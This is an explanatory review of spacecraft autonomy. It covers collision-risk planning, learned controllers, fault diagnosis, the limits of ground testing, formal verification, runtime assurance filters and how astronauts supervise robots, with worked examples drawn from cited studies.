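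In *Autonomous Onboard Risk Mitigation for Spacecraft Proximity Operations*, Sunderland, Takahashi and colleagues include such errors in the plan. Their software finds a set of burns that uses little fuel, then predicts how uncertain the chaser's position will become along the way. The prediction accounts for imperfect burns, forces missing from the model and the sensor readings the chaser should receive as it flies. The software uses this prediction to estimate the chance of a collision. If the risk is too high, it can send the chaser through a passively safe orbit on the way.

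The team, from the companies Kayhan Space and Astroscale and the University of Texas at Austin, designed the software for small satellites with slow processors and no special sensors. Its motion model accounts for the Earth's bulge and non-circular orbits. But the collision estimate assumes the two spacecraft pass each other quickly in nearly straight lines. This assumption suits chance encounters better than a slow approach, and Sunderland and colleagues left the estimate's accuracy at close range for later study. They tested the method only in simulation.

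The forecast also depends on accurate error estimates. DART's simulations left out its receiver's velocity error, so a risk calculation based on them would have greatly underestimated the danger of the real approach.

### Learning to steer by trial and error

Reinforcement learning moves nearly all the work to before the flight. Engineers let a program practise in a simulator, usually over a very large number of attempts, and reward it for good results. The outcome is a "policy", a rule that turns the current measurements into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average score, which has the form:

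score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once trained, the policy can respond almost at once, because it does not have to search for a route.

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 papers on such methods. The policies in these papers varied widely in how much they controlled. Some commanded thrust or turning forces directly, while others adjusted a conventional controller or chose which task to do next. In one design, the policy chose a velocity and a conventional controller worked out how to achieve it. Other policies only gave a conventional optimiser a starting guess. A bad thruster command moves the spacecraft, but a bad starting guess mainly delays the solution, provided the optimiser still checks the constraints.

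A high average score does not guarantee safety. Suppose a docking earns 100 points, a collision loses 1,000 and staying away earns nothing. A policy that docks 95% of the time and collides 5% of the time scores:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points

By this measure, a policy that collides with the target once in 20 attempts is better than one that never approaches it. A larger penalty would change the result, but Lu and colleagues note that penalties only encourage a policy to obey a limit and cannot guarantee that it will. Methods that set a separate limit on harm usually limit the average harm over many flights rather than the harm in each flight. Designers therefore often add a filter that checks the policy's commands, a form of runtime assurance.

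If Starek's planner finds no route, it reports the failure, which can trigger an escape. A simple policy instead always produces an action, even in a situation unlike any in its training, and that action may look no different from a good one. The policy's advantage is that it can learn to handle effects that are hard to write into equations, as long as the simulator includes them.

Most of the evidence for learned controllers still comes from simulation, but researchers have also tested them in space on the small satellites OPS-SAT and InnoCube and on Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. How much such a test shows depends on what the controller was allowed to command, since pointing a lone satellite requires much less trust than steering one past another. Lu and colleagues also found that the reported advantages over conventional methods depended on the test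 conditions and on which method researchers chose for comparison, so outperforming a badly tuned conventional controller is weak evidence for a learned one.

### Working out what has failed

Before it can plan around a broken thruster, a spacecraft has to know which thruster is broken. Model-based diagnosis, the method Remote Agent used in 1999, can often work this out from sensor readings. For example, a working thruster should warm its nozzle and speed the spacecraft up. If only one thing has gone wrong, the two readings together narrow down the fault:

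| Nozzle warms | Spacecraft speeds up | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The thruster is working |
| No | Yes | The temperature sensor has failed |
| Yes | No | The motion sensor has failed |
| No | No | The thruster or its fuel supply has failed |

The software could not tell a failed thruster from a failed sensor using the temperature sensor alone. Designers therefore have to think about diagnosis early, while they can still add or move sensors.

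Engineers often add fault management too late in a spacecraft's development for it to support choosing a safe manoeuvre in real time. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, published in August 2026, explains that they often add it after designing the spacecraft for normal operation. The paper describes a different approach for HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which a hub and eight small satellites will study turbulence in the solar wind.

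Qualtech Systems, a company working for NASA, built a model of HelioSwarm's requirements and main parts, including power, propulsion and communications. Its software then translated this into a model of how the parts could fail. The team used the second model to generate two standard analyses. A failure modes and effects analysis traces what would happen if each part failed. A fault tree works back from an unwanted event, such as losing contact with the Earth, to possible causes, such as a failed radio or a badly pointed antenna. The software also recommended where to place sensors.

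Because both models come from the same description, engineers can update the failure analysis when the design changes. This could help prevent mistakes like the forgotten radar limit on STS-32, but only if someone puts such limits into the model. The HelioSwarm work used early design information and has not been used to diagnose a fault in flight.

Other projects have used diagnosis software on running systems. Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO* describes software that detected and diagnosed faults in the power system of a small satellite kept aboard the International Space Station for an 18-month experiment from February 2022. In a simulation at JPL, diagnosis software worked alongside a program that checked whether enough healthy parts remained to control the spacecraft, a check that would have been useful on Starliner in 2024.

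Rue and Zimmer note that diagnosis is harder when readings are noisy or the spacecraft's behaviour keeps changing. A nozzle takes time to warm up, so a reading taken too early can make a working thruster appear to have failed. If the software waits longer, a chaser near its target may not have enough time to respond.

### What each method takes for granted

The methods described above depend on their sensors and models in different ways.

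| Method | What it needs from sensors | What it needs from its model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling-based planning | Accurate positions for the chaser, target and obstacles | A nearly circular orbit, and failed thrusters that stay off |
| Short-horizon optimisation | A good new estimate before each plan | Accurate predictions for a short time ahead |
| Planning with collision risk | Regular readings with errors of known size | Realistic figures for errors in burns and other forces |
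| Reinforcement learning | Readings similar to those in training | A simulator that covers the conditions of the flight |
| Model-based diagnosis | Enough sensors to tell one fault from another | A description of how each part works and can fail |

Frequent replanning makes some of these demands easier to meet. A chaser that measures its position every minute can use a rough model of air resistance, because it corrects the model's errors before they grow. But replanning does not help if the measurement is wrong, since each new plan starts from the same mistake.

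A spacecraft could combine the methods. Diagnosis would identify the failed thrusters, a tree search would find a route and an escape that did not need them, and short-horizon control would follow the route. A mistake in the diagnosis would affect every later step. In 2023, for example, the ispace lander rejected its working altitude sensor, so even a better planner would have started from the wrong height.

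## Why is ground testing not enough, and what can protect a flight?

Most of the methods for choosing a manoeuvre in real time have run only in simulation. Managers hesitate to fly software tested only that way, but some of the evidence they want can come only from a flight. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call this circular problem a "trust gap". Engineers test autonomous systems too little for people to trust them, and this lack of trust limits how much testing people allow.

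Learned controllers are rarely tested outside simulation. Of the 203 papers that Lu and colleagues reviewed, 189 relied on simulation or described no test that was clearly more realistic. Eleven used an embedded processor, real spacecraft parts or a laboratory robot. Three reported tests in orbit, and two of them described the same test.

No laboratory can reproduce weightlessness, sunlight, long distances and orbital motion together for hours. More money for ground tests would help, but it would not close the validation gap, the difference between what tests before flight can show and what a spacecraft will encounter in flight. Engineers can narrow the gap with more realistic tests and add checks that keep working during the flight.

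### Why recorded data cannot test a decision

Spacecraft engineers often test flight software by playing recorded data into it. A replay can show that the code runs on the flight computer, reads its inputs correctly and responds in time. But it cannot test a decision that would change later sensor readings, because the recorded data is fixed.

Suppose engineers test new software by replaying a recording from a chaser that closed on its target at a steady 0.1 metres per second. The software brakes at 50 metres. In flight, the next readings would show the chaser slowing down, but the recording still shows 0.1 metres per second. The software therefore commands more braking, and the replay ends with the chaser at the target anyway. Engineers can't tell from this whether the software would have stopped the chaser safely, stopped it too early or run out of propellant.

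A closed-loop test sends each command to a simulator, which calculates how the spacecraft would move and returns the matching sensor readings. Hobbs and colleagues want every stage of testing to be closed-loop. The result still depends on the simulator's accuracy. DART passed its simulations partly because its simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

### From simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues arrange closed-loop tests in order of realism, so that engineers find the cheap mistakes first.

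| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of cheap runs, including rare conditions | Anything missing from the equations |
| Flight processor, simulated spacecraft | Real computing speed, delays and message formats | Real sensors, wheels and thrusters |
| Flight hardware, simulated motion | Real control boards, wheels or cameras | The spacecraft's real movement and surroundings |
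| Robots imitating orbital motion | Real movement, light and noise, and sometimes contact | Full freedom of movement and, usually, full distance |
| Orbit | Everything at once | Many repetitions, and conditions too dangerous to try |

Simulation starts with textbook equations. A learned controller may need thousands to millions of practice runs, so its simulator must be simple enough to run fast. Engineers can also use a program to search for the conditions most likely to cause a failure, which finds rare problems sooner than random sampling. A slower, more detailed simulator then adds effects such as a motor reaching its maximum force.

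A trained network typically has two to six hidden layers with 32 to 512 nodes each, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and a small onboard computer can run it. Tests on the flight processor therefore check timing and communication with the rest of the spacecraft more than raw speed.

Laboratory robots often work at a reduced scale. If 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in orbit, a 1-centimetre error in a robot's position becomes a 10-metre error in the simulated flight. Scaled tests are therefore good for checking whether software can tolerate noisy measurements, but poor for checking accuracy at close range.

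Docking is especially hard to imitate on the ground. *Development of a Guidance, Navigation and Control Architecture and Validation Process* (Nolet, 2007) lists the requirements for a test rig, drawn from earlier work by Fehse. Both model satellites should have accurate masses and move and turn freely in every direction. The rig should cancel the effects of gravity, and the models should touch at realistic speeds and angles. Each requirement is difficult to meet alone, and meeting them all would be almost impossible without large compromises.

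### Real cameras at Stanford

Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory has measured part of the validation gap by replacing one simulated component at a time with a real one. Golan, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*, describe three testbeds:

- The Optical Stimulator places a small screen and lenses in front of a real camera. It can imitate a target at almost any distance, but a computer draws the scene.
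- TRON has two robot arms in a dark room, one holding a camera and the other a model satellite. A lamp imitates the Sun, and ten light boxes imitate the glow of the Earth. The shadows are real, but the room is only big enough for close approaches.
- GRAND generates satellite-navigation signals for real receivers, so it could expose the kind of receiver error that DART's simulation left out.

In one experiment, a simulated chaser began about 75 kilometres from its target and was supposed to end 50 metres away. Its software could use only the target's direction in camera images, which reveals little about distance. The team ran the approach once with computer-generated images and once with the Optical Stimulator's camera. By the end, the error in estimated position was 3,408 metres with the computer-generated images and 7,816 metres with the Optical Stimulator's camera.

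Both errors were far larger than the intended 50 metres. The simulation correctly showed that distance was the weak point, and an engineer could have rejected the method for a final approach on that evidence alone. But the simulation understated the error by more than half.

At close range, where TRON supplied the pictures, the average error rose from 91 millimetres in simulation to 181 millimetres with the real camera and lighting. The chaser also needed more propellant, enough for a total speed change of 43.5 millimetres per second instead of 32.8. At the closest point, part of the target was out of view and the rest was in harsh shadow, and the software commanded large burns that had not occurred in the simulation. A propellant budget based on the simulation would have been about a quarter less than the hardware test used in this phase.

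The factor of two is only a rough guide, because each comparison used one run of each kind. Even in the hardware tests, the computer applied each planned change of speed exactly, as if the thrusters were perfect. A real flight would add thruster errors to the camera errors that Stanford measured. The team tested navigation by satellite signals only in software, without GRAND's receivers.

### Docking inside the space station

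Nolet could test docking in weightlessness without risking an expensive spacecraft because he used SPHERES, a set of small satellites that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for experiments inside the International Space Station. Each was about 21 centimetres across, moved by puffs of gas, and found its position by timing ultrasound pulses from beacons on the walls.

Before sending new software to the station, the team flew the satellites across an air table at MIT. They checked that each satellite followed its path smoothly and repeatably, then loaded the settings for three-dimensional flight and checked that the program still ran. Finally, astronauts on the station quickly tested the satellites' thrusters and motion sensors.

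During one docking on 19 August 2006, the estimated positions of both satellites suddenly jumped, although video showed that the satellites themselves had not. The thrusters responded to the false movement, and the satellites bumped lightly before they were meant to touch. Nolet thought the ultrasound had probably bounced off nearby surfaces and arrived late. The same navigation software had not produced these jumps on the ground, probably because the beacons there were in different places.

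In another docking that day, the target had switched off its thrusters, so each time the chaser braked, its exhaust pushed the target away by up to 6 millimetres per second. The planned contact speed in an earlier docking had been 5 millimetres per second. Shuttle crews had met the same problem with far larger thrusters.

The team then activated a check that compared each set of ultrasound readings with the navigation filter's prediction and rejected any set that differed too much. In November 2006, all five docking attempts ended in closely aligned contact. During one attempt, infrared light from an astronaut's camera corrupted some readings, and the check discarded them. Two of the five were the first autonomous dockings with a tumbling target in weightlessness, although the target only imitated a tumble, turning steadily around one axis at 2.25 degrees per second.

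A similar rule later caused the ispace lander to reject a correct altitude reading. The rule worked on SPHERES because the bad readings came in short bursts and good ones soon followed. On the lander, the expected value was wrong, so the correct readings continually differed from it.

By the fourth test session, 82% of the experiments had succeeded, and all 15 in the fifth and sixth sessions succeeded. Nolet gives much of the credit to the checks before each session. But his count leaves out tests that failed because of low batteries, low fuel, thruster faults or the crew's actions, and a spacecraft on a real mission would have to survive some of these problems.

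Nolet proposes using SPHERES to test simulators, because it cannot directly test another spacecraft's cameras, thrusters or software. Engineers would enter figures for a SPHERES satellite's mass and thrusters into a simulator, compare its predictions with real flights, and then replace those figures with the new spacecraft's. This would confirm that the simulator calculates motion correctly, but would not catch an error in the new figures.

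### A CubeSat that had to avoid the Sun

Hobbs and colleagues took a learned controller from simulation to orbit on a six-unit CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. The controller had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. These goals sometimes conflict because the Sun's direction shifts as the satellite orbits the Earth. The network chose the orientations, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned the satellite to match.

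Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with a twin of the satellite's control board. They skipped tests with laboratory robots because the controller did not use vision. The processor tests revealed two problems that the simpler simulations had not. The network was sending new orientation commands before the satellite had settled from its last turn, so the team made the commands less frequent. The calculation of these commands also contained an error.

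In orbit, the controller kept the sensor near its assigned direction until the Sun came too close. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the controller's turn away from the Sun took the sensor outside the 30-degree limit, but the 45-degree margin from the Sun held throughout. Turning away was the right choice because the satellite could point in its assigned direction again later, while sunlight might damage the sensor permanently.

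The ground tests matched the flight well. Most of the time, the satellite's orientation differed from the predictions by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came just after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. But they made these comparisons after the flight, by rerunning the tests with the satellite's actual starting conditions. This is a fair test of the simulated physics, but it is easier than predicting a flight in advance. They acknowledge that nobody can know the starting conditions precisely days or weeks ahead, so tests before a flight can give only trends and likely limits.

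The test also involved only attitude, the direction in which the satellite points. A bad turn can cause a loss of power or radio contact, but ground operators can usually recover from it, unlike a collision. The CubeSat test is therefore good evidence that a learned controller can still work when moved from simulation to orbit, but little evidence that one could dock.

Other flights support the same limited conclusion. *LeLaR* (2025) describes the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit, on the InnoCube satellite. According to Lu and colleagues, the AI controller met its accuracy target of 1 degree per axis in all seven repeated trials, while the satellite's standard controller met it in three. On OPS-SAT, researchers tested the software and its connections to the satellite but never let a learned controller steer.

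The Astrobee robot on the space station changed its position as well as its direction. Under learned control, it undocked and moved away slightly less than the commanded half metre, which was close enough to count as a success. Its first attempt to redock triggered a safety recovery. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

### How much eight successful runs can prove

A few successful tests leave room for a high failure rate. If software fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

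chance of n runs without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with n clean runs, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

upper limit with 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Software that fails almost one time in three could thus still pass all eight hardware tests. One failure among the eight would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 47%. To show that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run took one 93-minute orbit in real time, the tests would run nonstop for more than six months.

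The formula also assumes that the tests represent flight conditions and that the software stays the same. Neither assumption fully held for the CubeSat tests, which the team used to find and correct mistakes. Strictly, every correction creates a new program and resets the count to zero. Software that kept learning in orbit would be even harder to assess, because it could change after its last ground test. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers have not yet established how to verify such software.

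Three thousand simulations are easy to run, and the CubeSat team ran thousands. But the results put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If a simulator leaves out a receiver's velocity error, even a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how that error will affect a real flight.

For this reason, hardware tests are more useful for checking the simulator than for counting failures. If eight varied hardware runs closely match their simulations, engineers have more reason to trust the thousands of other simulated runs. Hobbs and colleagues similarly recommend using fast simulations to develop the software, processor tests to check timing and connections, and hardware tests for the riskiest situations.

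### Proving that an approach is safe

Formal verification can cover infinitely many possible flights with one calculation. It works out a region that contains every position and speed the spacecraft could reach. If no part of that region breaks a rule, no flight that fits the model can break it.

Suppose a chaser starts between 90 and 110 metres from its target and closes at between 0.09 and 0.11 metres per second. After 500 seconds it has moved between 45 and 55 metres, so:

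nearest possible distance = 90 − 55 = 35 metres

farthest possible distance = 110 − 45 = 65 metres

This proves that the chaser will still be at least 35 metres away for every starting point and speed within those ranges, including the worst combination, which random tests might never try.

Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, applied this idea to a 500-kilogram chaser approaching a target in geostationary orbit. They used the Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill equations and a simple controller that calculates thrust directly from position and velocity. The chaser had to obey these rules:

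- No thrust could exceed 10 newtons in either direction of motion.
- Within 100 metres of the target, the chaser's speed could not exceed 5 centimetres per second.
- Within the same distance, it had to stay inside a cone from which it could see the target properly.
- If it lost power, it had to drift past without hitting the target.

The starting region was centred 900 metres below the target and 400 metres behind it, and extended 25 metres from that point in each direction. Verification programs showed that every flight from this region would obey the rules for about four and a half hours, even if the power failed at any moment between 120 and 125 minutes. One program took between 30 seconds and 10 minutes to check all the rules. Proving safety for a power failure at any time would mean repeating the calculation for other short periods.

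The programs deliberately overestimate the region the chaser could reach. They may therefore reject a safe approach, but they should not accept a dangerous one. For some starting directions, Chan and Mitra could not show that a power failure would be safe at even one moment. A designer can use such a result to rule out those directions before building anything.

The proof has serious practical limits. It treats the target as a point inside a box with a radius of 0.1 metres, while real satellites range from about 1 to 100 metres across. Chan and Mitra acknowledge that a reasonably larger box would have failed the test for a power loss. They also left out movement out of the orbital plane and the last 10 metres before docking, and they assumed that the chaser always knew its position and velocity.

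Neural networks are much harder to verify than this simple controller. Existing proof methods can handle only a few changing quantities over a short time, so Hobbs and colleagues consider them impractical for complex spacecraft control.

Engineers can prove the safety of a small program that checks a planner's plans, instead of proving the safety of the complicated planner itself. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) presents a design for such a checker for satellites that photograph the Earth. Ground teams usually send these satellites hundreds or thousands of timed commands, and have only four to eight opportunities a day to do so. With a checker aboard, they could send a short request, such as an order to download an image, and let the satellite expand it into as many as eleven commands.

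The checker contains a model of each device's possible states and the changes between them. For example, the radio's modulator may switch on only when its amplifier is already on, and the camera must not start taking pictures while the satellite points at the Sun. If a sequence breaks one of these rules, the checker rejects it before the satellite carries out any of it. The planner can then be as complicated as its designers like, provided the checker's rules are complete and correct.

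### Checking each command in flight

Runtime assurance checks a controller's commands as it issues them. A separate program sits between the controller and the thrusters, and blocks or changes any command that would break a safety limit. Engineers can then try less proven software in orbit without testing everything first, because a bad command should not reach the thrusters.

A limit on closing speed makes a simple example. The chaser may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer:

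highest safe closing speed = 0.05 + 0.001 × distance

The speed limit is 0.15 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres and 0.06 metres per second at 10 metres. These numbers are invented, but *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses a speed limit that depends on distance in the same way.

Suppose the chaser is 100 metres away and closing at 0.10 metres per second, and its controller commands it to speed up by 0.001 metres per second every second. A switching system would allow this until the chaser reached the limit, after about 45 seconds. It would then hand control to a backup, which might brake, move to a safe position or finish the job with a simpler method.

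A filtering system acts earlier and changes the command as little as it can. It first calculates the margin, which is the highest safe speed minus the actual speed. One possible rule lets the chaser use up no more than 1% of the margin each second:

highest safe acceleration = 0.01 × margin − 0.001 × closing speed

The last term is there because the speed limit falls as the chaser moves closer. In this example the margin is 0.05 metres per second, so:

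highest safe acceleration = 0.01 × 0.05 − 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0004 metres per second squared

The filter reduces the requested acceleration from 0.001 to 0.0004 metres per second squared, and the approach continues. If the chaser reaches 0.15 metres per second while still 100 metres away, the margin is zero and the formula gives −0.00015, so the chaser must brake. For a 500-kilogram chaser, this takes a force of only 0.075 newtons. The example ignores orbital drift, which a real filter would include.

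Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function. A filter can combine several such rules, such as limits on speed, direction and distance, and look for the command closest to the original that satisfies them all. Switching usually deals with one or a few limits at a time and tends to interrupt more, but it suits some limits better. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) uses switching for a fuel limit, which makes sense because no change to a later command can bring back fuel the spacecraft has already used.

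The docking study tested two switching methods and two filtering methods on a simulated approach, using an aggressive controller that did not account for safety. Switching based on a formula stepped in when the chaser reached its limit. Switching based on predictions of the chaser's path took about 11 times as much computing and "chattered", repeatedly swapping between the main controller and the backup. Predictions are still useful where engineers cannot write the safe region as a formula.

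Docking is especially difficult for a filter because it has to prevent a collision but allow contact. *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) proves that, from suitable starting conditions, a chaser can still reach its target in a finite time despite the disturbances in its model. Designers can also set a minimum contact speed so that the chaser does not hover just short of the port.

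A filter of this kind needs access to the thruster commands, but the CubeSat's network chose orientations. Hobbs and colleagues note that protection at that level can only change the controller's goal or switch to another controller, so it tends to intervene more often than necessary. They have not yet reported how the safety system performed on the CubeSat.

### Warning of poor performance

A spacecraft can also carry a monitor that predicts when its controller will perform badly. The CubeSat team developed one called BetterNet, which uses the activity inside the neural network as well as its final output. Engineers fitted it to simulation results to estimate the chance that the controller would meet both its pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. It also scores how unusual a situation is compared with those simulations.

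On data from the flight, BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor went outside its pointing limit. In a close approach, a warning that early would leave time to stop and hold position or switch to a simpler controller. The score for unusual situations correctly stayed low, because the simulations had included similar situations.

This result is promising, but a single event cannot show how often the monitor would give a false alarm or miss a real problem. The Sun's movement is easy to predict, so a short calculation could have given at least as much warning. Such a monitor would be more valuable for problems that engineers cannot calculate in advance, but the flight did not test it on one.

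### If the model or the estimate is wrong

Formal proofs and runtime assurance both depend on a model of how the spacecraft moves, and runtime assurance also needs a correct estimate of where it is. Suppose a chaser is 20 metres from its target but its software estimates 100 metres. The filter would apply the earlier formula correctly but approve a dangerous approach at 0.15 metres per second, when the correct limit is 0.07.

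A filter could not have saved DART if it had used the same faulty navigation estimate as the rest of the spacecraft. A monitor for unusual situations might also have missed the problem, because the estimated distance and speed were ordinary.

Designers can allow for errors whose maximum size is known. If the distance estimate may be wrong by up to 10 metres, the filter can subtract 10 metres before calculating the speed limit. The chaser will approach more slowly than it needs to most of the time, but it will stay within the safe speed for its true distance. The same method works for thrusters that may be somewhat weaker than expected. It fails if the real error is larger than the allowance, or if the model leaves out something important, such as a thruster that sticks open.

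*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) says that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that engineers should state clearly what it does not guarantee. Engineers could also program a spacecraft to check some of the conditions the argument depends on. If a proof covers only approaches that begin within a certain region, the software can block any approach that would begin outside it. If the proof assumes that the measured position is accurate to 10 metres, the software can compare two sensors and hold the spacecraft at a distance when they differ by more than that.

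The two sensors must be independent, as DART's investigators recommended for collision avoidance. Ground controllers or a crew can sometimes provide another check if they have their own view of the approach and enough time to act.

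## How should people and machines share the work?

How well ground controllers or a crew can check a spacecraft depends on how the mission divides the work. There are four main arrangements:

- **Direct remote control.** A person steers the machine continuously.
- **Approval of each plan.** Software may propose a plan, but the machine does nothing until a person agrees.
- **Supervised autonomy.** A person sets goals and limits, then watches the machine work and can intervene.
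- **Independent action with later review.** The machine acts within standing rules, and people examine the record afterwards.

### One damaged panel

Suppose a small meteoroid has cracked a spacecraft's solar panel, and a robot arm with a camera has to photograph the damage without hitting the panel. Under direct control, an operator watches the camera picture and moves the arm with a joystick. With plan approval, software proposes a path for the arm, and the operator checks it, changes it if necessary and approves it.

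Under supervised autonomy, the operator tells the robot to photograph the whole crack and keep its arm at least 30 centimetres from the panel. The robot finds the crack, chooses the camera angles and moves while the operator watches. A robot acting independently would detect that the panel's power had dropped, inspect it without being asked, and send back the pictures with a record of what it did.

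| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | The operator, through the camera | The operator | The operator, through the arm | The operator, if the delay is short |
| Approval of each plan | Software and the operator | The operator, before each movement | The robot | The operator beforehand, then mainly the robot |
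| Supervised autonomy | The robot, with the operator watching | The robot, within the operator's limits | The robot | The robot, or the operator if the delay is short |
| Independent action | The robot | The robot, within rules set earlier | The robot | Only the robot |

An operator who sees the arm about to hit something can stop it only after the picture has reached the operator and the command has travelled back:

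distance moved before stopping = speed × round-trip delay

At 5 centimetres per second, the arm moves about 4 centimetres during a 0.85-second delay, 13 centimetres during a signal's round trip to the Moon, and 75 metres during an average round trip to Mars. An operator on Earth therefore cannot stop an arm on Mars in time. Even under supervised autonomy, an arm at that distance acts independently between contacts.

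Plan approval still works at Mars, but slowly. If the inspection needs 40 camera positions and the operator approves each one separately, signal travel alone takes nearly 17 hours. Approving all 40 together reduces that to 25 minutes, but the operator can't use the first picture to choose the second position. A mission can also change the arrangement during a job. It might let the robot take photographs freely but require approval before it cuts away a torn piece of panel, because nobody can undo the cut.

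### Astronauts working beside robots

Signal delay hardly matters when an astronaut and a robot work side by side, but the robot can hurt the astronaut. Luebbers, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration*, describe a Mars crew building a habitat while robots help carry heavy or awkward equipment. A pressurised suit limits the astronaut's movement and field of view, so the astronaut may not see a robot arm coming or be able to step aside. A collision could injure the astronaut or damage the suit.

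An astronaut and a robot working together each have to recognise what the other is about to do. Luebbers and colleagues suggest a display in the astronaut's view that explains the robot's decisions. A stop button would help less if the astronaut had both hands on a load, so the robot would also need its own limits on speed and force near people.

Space station crews already share their cabin with robots. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, list several, including the humanoid Robonaut 2 and the free-flying Astrobee. Work inside a cabin provides little evidence about the safety of heavy construction beside someone in a spacesuit, where even a small tear could be fatal.

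### Commanding surface robots from orbit

A crew orbiting Mars could command robots on the surface without the long communication delay to Earth. Space agencies have tested this idea by having astronauts on the space station command robots on Earth.

Some of these tests used direct control. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) describes the KONTUR-2 experiments, in which astronauts felt a robot's contact forces through a joystick with a delay of only 20 to 30 milliseconds. Another experiment showed that this kind of control could still work with a constant delay of about 850 milliseconds. In ESA's Analog-1 experiment, an astronaut used video and force feedback to collect rocks with a rover on Earth while geologists gave advice. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) treats this as a practical alternative to autonomy for jobs that leave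 time to consult people.

NASA tested supervised autonomy in the summer of 2013. Three astronauts on the International Space Station each spent about two hours commanding K10, a rover in an outdoor test area at Ames Research Center in California. They sent it command sequences and followed its progress on a three-dimensional display, while its software kept it from driving into hazards. According to *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017), the astronauts maintained a good understanding of the situation with little effort, and all their interventions succeeded. The rover was in use for more than half the time.

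A later experiment, SUPVIS Justin, resembled the damaged-panel example. Astronauts on the space station supervised a humanoid robot on Earth as it serviced solar panels in a simulated interplanetary mission. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) explains that engineers chose supervised autonomy because longer communication delays force a compromise between autonomy, risk and efficiency.

The Surface Avatar experiments, led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with ESA, let the astronaut choose how directly to control the robots for each job. In July 2023, Frank Rubio directed three robots to take a seismometer from a lunar lander and place it on the ground. ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth* reports that he mostly gave commands by pointing and clicking, and took direct control when he needed to.

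Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the final session, on 24 July 2025. He told one to find sample containers and another to carry them to a lander, and did other work in the meantime. The organisers had secretly jammed a leg on a small four-legged robot called Bert. Kim had it try different gaits and rated them until it found a way to walk on three legs. He then drove it through a cave by joystick. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that he finished every task, including optional ones, within two and a half hours.

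These experiments show that one astronaut can direct several robots and switch between arrangements. They are weaker evidence about which arrangement works best, because none of them compared the same job done in different ways. The robots were also on Earth, close to the engineers who had built them, whereas a crew at Mars would have to repair a broken robot themselves or do without it.

### Trusting a machine the right amount

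A supervisor has to know when to rely on the machine. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how reliable the machine is at a given job. A supervisor who trusts the machine too much misses its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little overrides its good decisions.

Suppose a robot correctly judges 98 out of 100 possible cracks, while a person looking at the same pictures gets 90% right. The results depend on which of the robot's answers the person replaces:

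| What the person does | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 98 |
| Replaces 20 answers chosen at random | 80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.90 = 96.4 |
| Replaces 5 doubtful answers, including both mistakes | 95 + 5 × 0.90 = 99.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result by knowing where the machine is likely to fail. Overriding the machine without that knowledge makes the result worse.

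In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different space companies in November 2023 and found doubts about both people and machines. Some interviewees trusted an autonomous system more than an operator making quick decisions under pressure. One feared that operators would take over and burn all the propellant. Another worked for a company that let people abort its spacecraft's operations to increase trust, even though a badly timed abort could increase the danger. Five interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the abort example suggests that human overrides can add risk.

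Trust may also develop differently in a simulator. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), a study outside spaceflight, found that people working with a real robot based their trust on being near it and watching it. In the virtual version, trust depended more on whether the robot's alerts had been correct. A crew trained mostly in simulators might therefore need time with the real robot to learn how much to trust it.

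### Workload and taking over

Supervising robots can take much less work than driving them. In a 60-minute underground robotics competition described in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), one person supervised four robots. The supervisor drove them by remote control only to launch them and during five interventions, including one to guide a robot through fog, and spent the rest of the time watching video and checking the robots' reports. The interventions were crucial to the result, so the supervisor had to be ready to take over.

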